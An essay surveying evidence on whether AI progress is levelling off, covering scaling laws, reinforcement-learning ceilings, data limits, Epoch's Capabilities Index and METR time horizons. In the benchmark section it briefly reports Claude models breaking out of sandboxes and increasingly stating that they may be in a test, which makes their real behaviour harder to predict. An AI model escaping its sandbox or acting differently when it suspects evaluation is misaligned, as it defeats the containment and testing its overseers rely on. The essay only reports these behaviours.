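Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to how the program chose parents. It rewarded any small change that made a picture look more like the target, so the networks accumulated these changes without an overall plan.

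An obvious objection to this comparison is that the pictures became targets only after somebody had stumbled on them, and a search that may end anywhere has a much easier job than one that must end at a particular picture. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a human user would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They answer that we should judge such a search by how regularly it finds something interesting. That is reasonable for art, but AI developers want something in particular, though general intelligence is a much broader target than a particular picture.

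### The same skull with different insides

Gradient descent easily reaches the target that 30,000 generations of breeding failed to reach. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the bred skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a network with the same layout new random weights and trained it on the colour of every pixel. It learned to draw a skull that looks identical to the original.

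The researchers then compared the units inside the two networks. Each unit has an output for every pixel, so they could draw it as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final picture.

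Changing one weight at a time made the difference clearer. In the bred network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth and varying another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two halves of the face, although one could draw both, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They compare it to a program that works but is hard to extend because the same code is copied into many places. If large models have this structure, it could make them worse at learning new things and at handling problems with few examples.

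The order of learning may be part of the cause. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything like a skull, and later generations built on it. The trained network had to learn the whole picture at once. But gradient descent may not be the cause, since Woolley and Stanley also got bloated networks from evolution when they gave it a fixed target.

These findings may not apply to language models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from treating symmetry as a general rule, but one that had to draw millions of skulls might. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Also, people produced the bred networks by choosing pictures for their regularity and their potential to become something else, and nobody knows how to make such choices for a model of all human text.

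Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly indirect. They asked GPT-3 how many things someone has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three attempts. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. This suggests that GPT-3 had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean either that it has one procedure or that its separate procedures have fewer gaps. Answers alone can't settle the question, so research on models' internal workings is more useful here. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which kept track of the board using a large collection of narrow rules for particular squares.

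### Tests of the idea in 2026

If messy structure does harm, networks with tidy structure should be better at learning new things without losing old ones. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks to open and close the skull's mouth 30 times, using only the pixels in one region of the picture. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face gradually degraded in networks trained from scratch.

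The bred network's advantage depended on what it was being taught. It forgot badly too when the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, a change that didn't fit the network's structure. In a simpler test with V-shaped curves, a tidy network they had built by hand kept its advantage only if they changed the curve in small stages.

Extra units helped Safran and Shamir's networks avoid bad minima, but adding them to the bred network made it forget more, apparently because training used them for new shortcuts. Yet among the networks trained from scratch, fairly large and deep ones did better than those with the compact bred layout. So the experiment doesn't support a simple rule that larger networks forget more.

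In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to get gradient descent itself to produce more regular structure. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and added a term to the first network's loss that rewarded activity that was easy to compress. The idea is that regular patterns compress better than irregular ones.

One of their tests was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 at 97. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps around to 3. A small transformer trained with weight decay got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps. On new problems it scored close to zero for tens of thousands of steps, then improved rapidly and reached 99% after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. With the second network's help, a typical run reached 99% on new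 problems in about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the second network.

Even the unassisted run did not stay stuck. After it reached a nearly perfect fit with a useless solution, ordinary training with weight decay still led it to a good one. Earlier research on a similar task had found that the regular internal patterns behind this kind of sudden improvement form gradually, long before accuracy on new problems starts to rise.

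Stanley co-wrote all three papers on fractured representations, and their own training experiments use small networks. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work. So the papers make a good case that networks with low loss can still differ greatly in quality, but a much weaker one that such differences limit today's largest models.

### A speculative way to better solutions

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a self-described speculative proposal, the essayist Gwern suggests that the usual way of training large models misses much better solutions. Gwern recommends training networks far larger than their data seem to require, with very high learning rates and strong regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions). "Catapulting" happens when a large step throws the weights out of a steep valley. Gwern expects such a network to memorise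 little and perform poorly until near the end of training, then reach a region where it generalises very well.

If this is right, the main obstacle is how laboratories choose their methods, not the weights or the architecture. Anyone who judged the new method by its early results would abandon it. The research field would then be stuck in a local optimum, and the new method would still use neural networks and gradient descent.

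*Flatland*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that very large steps can push a network into extremely flat regions of the loss landscape, which many researchers associate with good generalisation. But a network that gets there too early may get stuck before it learns anything useful.

People also disagree about whether language models already grok. The blogger Goedecke discusses a paper arguing that they do, because their test results rise, fall and then jump while the amount they have memorised grows steadily. He finds it hard to distinguish this from ordinary generalisation, and reads Gwern as claiming that at least one more giant leap is to come. Training results are a poor guide to whether Gwern is right. In the division experiment, accuracy on the training problems looked almost perfect for about 78,000 steps before the network learned to divide.

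## How much improvement do scaling laws leave?

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to predict how good it will be. They train many smaller models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to larger sizes. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law.

The best-known one comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

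L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow, while A and B set their scale. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text.

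The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model like this, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

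Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, because each parameter needs about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The larger model therefore needs about a hundred times as much computation. The removable part of the loss, everything above E, halves from 0.247 to 0.124.

These losses are easier to interpret as probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 14.4%. At 1.81 the figure is 16.3%, and at the floor of 1.69 it would be 18.5%.

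### Mistakes in fitting the curve

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the published constants fit the data badly (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours in a chart and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Rounding explains part of the difference. The rest arose because the program that fitted the original curve stopped before it had found the best constants. It averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them, so the remaining improvements were too small to keep it running. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this.

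The table compares the two sets of constants:

| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, Epoch's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two floors differ by 0.13, about the reduction in loss that the published formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. So even with good data, we remain very unsure how much further larger models could reduce the loss.

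An earlier mistake had done the field more harm. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The team took losses from partway through the schedule, before the falling learning rate had brought the loss down, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

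For about two years, developers built models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, whereas the best ratio is about 20. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and did better on a wide range of tests. Each larger model had improved on the last, so developers could not have inferred from those improvements that they were dividing their computation badly between model size and training text.

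### Expensive progress without a sudden stop

Every increase in parameters and text lowers the predicted loss, but each halving of the part that scaling can remove takes about a hundred times as much computation. With the published constants, removing nine-tenths of that part would take around five million times Chinchilla's computation. By contrast, once gradient descent has settled at a local minimum, no number of further small steps will lower the loss.

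Hoffmann and colleagues say that the floor E should correspond to the unpredictability of ordinary text, so E isn't a local minimum either. Suppose the training text were a record of fair coin tosses. The best possible predictor would give heads and tails 50% each, and its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69 per toss. No set of weights could do better, because the remaining loss comes from the randomness of the coin.

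But we can't confirm that from the fit. If transformers had a weakness that neither size nor data could fix, the resulting loss would be included in E, and nobody has independently measured how predictable text is. E also depends on the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for example, uses E = 1.9 in its experiments.

The formula is also a good guide to the next few increases in scale but a poor guide to where improvement ends, because its predictions are uncertain for models far beyond the range of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results at the largest sizes, and the last rows of the table extend the curve a very long way.

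### Why loss is a poor measure of ability

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The loss is an average over every token. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine words and symbols, so a model that learns to get the few decisive ones right may lower its average loss only slightly.

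Long tasks magnify small improvements too. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who looked only at how often the model finished the task would see a sudden new ability, although its accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

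The reverse happens near the top of a test. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They estimate that ten times the training computation multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model at 50% would rise to 69%, and one at 90% would rise to 95%. The second gain is smaller because the model has fewer questions left to get right, even though computation has the same effect on the odds.

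In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use this gap to distinguish a weak claim, that error falls as a power of computation, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that experiments can refute the weak claim but not the strong one, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. This is a fair objection to promises of general intelligence, and it applies equally to the helicopter argument when its supporters don't specify which abilities will never appear.

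But scaling has brought new abilities in the past. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3's text was qualitatively better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts that the smaller model lacked. So lower loss has been a good sign of greater ability, even though no formula converts loss into ability.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

The share of problems solved, the usual goal of reinforcement learning, can't rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits its progress well:

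R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, R_max is the ceiling that share approaches with more training, and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the computation that produces half the total gain, and k is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and k = 2. It reaches 45% at C_mid, 54% with twice as much computation, and 58% with four times as much. Unlimited further training would add only about two more percentage points.

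Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. To check their curves, they fitted them to the first half of a run and compared the forecast with the second half. The forecasts were accurate, even for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceilings differed between training recipes. In one comparison, the difference came from tiny rounding errors. One program wrote the model's answers and another used them to update the weights, and rounding made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about two percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

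Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed training at first, so a developer who compared only early results could easily choose the recipe that ends up worse. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

This is the clearest measured case of a training method with its own ceiling, near which more of the same training hardly helps. But the researchers raised the ceiling with ordinary engineering changes, without replacing the transformer. The effect of each change depended on the rest of the training setup. For example, with all the best choices combined, removing the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still mattered for the larger one.

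*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests that factors such as the training data, the quality of the answer checker and the architecture can move the performance ceiling, while others, such as the order of the problems, mainly affect how fast training approaches that ceiling. It treats the equations as a way to interpret results, not as a universal law.

### Is the ceiling real?

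A fitted ceiling predicts the results of training that nobody has done. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that researchers can't identify the ceiling reliably unless the run is long enough for performance to level off.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in computation brings the same gain. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. The two formulas were nearly indistinguishable over those steps. The researchers continued both runs to step 350, at almost twice the computation. The mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler formula, which has no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for programming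 and planning tests than for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning may teach a model something new, or it may only make the model use its existing abilities more often. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, because they had become more reliable but less varied. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

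The researchers also compared how the models solved 240 problems. The trained model used fewer methods per problem than the original, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same problem. These methods could be new, or the original model could have used them too rarely to appear in 16 tries. In the researchers' mathematical model, changing only how often a network uses each method can produce gains as well as losses.

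If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities from pretraining, better pretraining should raise the ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* supports this with experiments in which pretraining loss predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning better than its performance beforehand. However, it could estimate the ceiling only for tiny models, with 20 million parameters.

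### The price of practice and of thinking longer

Even if reinforcement learning has no fixed ceiling, it may become too expensive to continue. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the cost from charts that OpenAI had published of its reasoning models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

Giving a model 100 times as much computation to think with before answering raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. In a later chart, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate fairly well.

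Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as the last. Other researchers estimate that giving a model 1,000 times as much computation for thinking improves it about as much as one such step. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, Ord concludes that matching one step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning computation.

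The early gains nevertheless took little extra computation, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pretraining computation to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. A millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every processor in one of the largest data centres with five data centres. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase, after which further gains would require large increases in total computation.

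That would leave longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model. For a company with millions of users, running a model that thinks 30 times longer can cost far more than a larger training run.

The millionfold figure is very uncertain. It comes from one company's charts, which have no numbers on the computation axis, and it multiplies several rough estimates. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as thinking time, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. Ord's calculation also assumes that the recipe stays roughly the same, whereas Khatri and colleagues got higher ceilings by changing it. But his main point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a method that needs ten times the computation for each equal gain can't keep up its early pace for long.

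### Running out of text

The scaling formula assumes that developers can always find more text. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, and a model trained with a hundred times the computation would need about 14 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that, if trends continued, sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training models on about as much text as people have ever made public. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than the best ratio requires.

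Suppose a developer keeps Chinchilla's training text and makes the model infinitely large. Under the formula with its published constants, the loss falls only to 1.85. A model ten times larger than Chinchilla, trained on ten times the text, reaches 1.81. Epoch's constants lead to the same conclusion, although the difference is much smaller. A shortage of text would therefore create a new floor above E, even if the architecture could do better with more text.

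Developers can delay a shortage of training text by repeating what they have, but they can't prevent it this way. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text about four times was nearly as good as having four times as much new text, but that further repetition helped less and less. If the model grows along with the data, four times the text supports roughly sixteen times the computation.

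Villalobos and colleagues mention other options, including text written by models, learning from fields with plentiful data, and methods that learn more from each example. Text written by models is most promising where a computer can check it. A program that rejects false proofs adds information the model didn't have, but there is no comparable test for an essay about the causes of a war. Reinforcement learning already uses such checks. Khatri and colleagues could train repeatedly on the same roughly 50,000 problems because the model wrote new attempts each time.

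Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on many others. The Gemma model, which is from a different family, got worse on every kind of test outside mathematics. So besides a large supply of correct solutions, developers need text that suits the model and covers what they want it to retain.

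### Smaller models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the field has put too much faith in size. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. She is more direct in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, saying that the link between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

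Hooker's best evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about the essay, lists Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker finds the same trend in two years of results from a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that need little extra training computation, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason in writing. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

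Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, though. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's computation, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Developers have good reason to train small models for this long, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. But a fivefold saving is large, and the scaling formula would have predicted a lower loss for Falcon. Better data and training methods must therefore account for much of Llama's advantage.

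Mertens and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against Hooker's view, although they weren't responding to it. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of training computation from those of general technical progress, the developer's own methods, and the individual model. For the best models, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance. The leading model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much as the leading one at the start. General technical progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

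They found large gains in efficiency among smaller models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Hooker's examples fit this result. A small new model can outperform a large old one, but the lead of the best new models still comes mostly from computation.

The study has limits. It compares existing models instead of varying computation in an experiment. Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32% of the differences in score. Its measure of computation covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning and thinking time, and its data end before developers greatly expanded either.

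More computation can also increase the advantage of a better method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and about 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, researchers who tested both only with little computation would have underestimated it, and the next architecture could be hard to recognise for the same reason.

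Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow considerably if computation stops growing so quickly. Hardware can also delay larger models even when their design is ready. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that most available chips can't efficiently run models with tens of trillions of parameters, and predicts the next increase in size for late 2026 or early 2027. A slowdown caused by a lack of chips would be little evidence of the limits of transformers, but it could look the same as reaching those limits on a chart of test scores over time.

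## Has measured progress levelled off?

A plateau is a period when more resources bring little or no further improvement. The evidence for one would be new models that cost more than old ones but score hardly any better on several tests, including tests with many problems still unsolved. A score of 98% can't rise much even if models keep improving, and a few months without gains may only mean that no company has recently released a large model.

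Fast progress so far doesn't rule out a plateau soon. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially at first, then more slowly as food runs short. Their numbers follow an S-curve, the early part of which is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential.

### Two curves that start out the same

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, so that it reaches 2^t after t periods. Compare it with an S-curve that has the same starting point and a ceiling of 1,000:

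S(t) = 1,000 · 2^t / (999 + 2^t)

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by 3%, which is too small for most measurements to detect. After fifteen, the exponential is more than thirty times as large as the S-curve. The ratio between them after t periods is about 1 + 2^t/1,000, so the gap becomes obvious only when the S-curve is well on its way to its ceiling. If the ceiling were a million, the curves would still differ by only about 3% after fifteen periods.

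Past growth can therefore show that a plateau hasn't begun, but not how far away it is. To know the distance, we would need independent knowledge of the ceiling, like the formula for the power a hummingbird needs to hover.

### One scale for many tests

No single test has stayed useful long enough to measure the full course of AI progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon ace each new test, researchers then write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two.

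Epoch AI's answer is its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines at least four test scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests. The index assigns each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Take a test with D = 150 and a = 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability rises by ten points each time, but the last ten points add only ten percentage points to the score. Every test thus has its own S-curve, and results on one test will flatten even if ability keeps rising steadily.

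The index's scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new data.

In figures that Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026, the record score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The record had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, which scored 126.2 at its release in March 2023. Almost a year later it was 126.5, so it was reasonable to suspect a plateau in February 2024. Then o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, which looked for the date when the pace changed, found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

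We can test the straight line against new models. Epoch fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026, and for early September it predicts 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 170.8. No model had beaten Fable 5 for almost three months when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch gave Astra 167, which is within that range. If the next record had instead come in late September and only just beaten Fable 5, it would have fallen below Epoch's range, an early sign of levelling off.

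Gary Marcus said in a lecture in October 2025 that the gains from scaling had already begun to fade. According to R&D World, his examples were Meta's Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which was "just okay". Epoch's figures support him on Llama 4. The stronger of the two versions in its index scored 133 in April 2025, when the record was nearly 145. But that was one company's failure, and GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the trend line. GPT-5 may have disappointed people because the previous record, set two months earlier, was already 147.5.

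### Tests that run out of questions

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch, shows how quickly models can climb a single test's S-curve. When the test appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in a table that the software company Vellum reproduces, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. The later scores come from a revised set of problems, so they aren't exactly comparable with the first, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the rise. The problems are well-posed and have answers that a program can check, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a question worth asking. It also has almost no room left to record further progress.

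When scores are close to a test's maximum, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from an Anthropic test with 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The gain is only 8.3 percentage points, but the share missed fell by almost half, from 18.7% to 10.4%.

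These vulnerabilities were already public, so a model might have read about some of them in training. Evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, avoids that problem because it concerns previously unknown bugs in a real program. A Mozilla engineer says that each round of bug-hunting with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results. That isn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla works closely with Anthropic.

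Progress can also mean lower costs. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its lead on a test of scientific work was nine points, again at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, and the announcement doesn't give the cost of training. But if the figures are right, developers were still getting more out of each dollar of use in late 2026.

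Other problems affect tests at any level. The software around a model can change its score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Models' output also increasingly includes statements that they may be in a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 produced such statements more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result.

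### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, avoids percentages by measuring difficulty in human time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over each task, then see which tasks a model completes. According to Second Thoughts, the original set ran from 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then fits a curve that we can write as

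chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

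*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). That is at the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable.

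The error margins were already large before that. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and there weren't enough harder ones to show where it would fail. With a range that wide, we might not be able to distinguish the exponential from the S-curve in the table above even after ten periods, when one is twice the other. So we can't tell from METR's measure whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

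The earlier record is clearer and doesn't point to a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised task set, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The original estimate was seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller change, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. The figures differ partly because they compare different periods.

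In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to be very informative. A computer scores all of them, which leaves little room for judgment. None involves working with or against other autonomous agents, and very few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently. He also objects that the human times come from a small sample of the researchers' own peers.

These objections would matter less if a model's horizon on real tasks were always a constant fraction of METR's figure. If it were always a tenth, for example, the horizon would be shorter but would still double just as often. To show that progress on real work is slower, critics need measurements of real work over time.

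### Research tasks inside the laboratories

OpenAI began publishing such measurements in September 2026. It reported how often its models completed tasks of different lengths for its own researchers each month from January to July. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam interpreted these data as showing that the length of research task that models could do unaided had stayed near 15 minutes through July.

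OpenAI published a longer series in November, and Google DeepMind released similar data for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools.

Naam compares these with the task lengths predicted from Epoch's index. Among the models METR tested, a rise of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would double it roughly every four months. The predicted lengths are nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real length, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real length. METR expected some gap because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers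 whose times it uses, but that explains only part of the difference.

The gap is also growing, which matters more for the plateau question. Naam finds that task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. These figures are the most worrying for anyone who expects gains on tests to carry over into research.

They cover only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed. As models improve, researchers can give them harder problems of the same length, or explain less. The success rate could stay flat while the models got better, and Naam's adjustment may not fully correct for this. He doesn't claim that AI has stopped improving, and he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". He disputes the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. He estimates that the feedback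 from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggests instead that progress has sped up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the present acceleration. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it isn't confident about that.

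This result is stronger than what Anthropic reported in September. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

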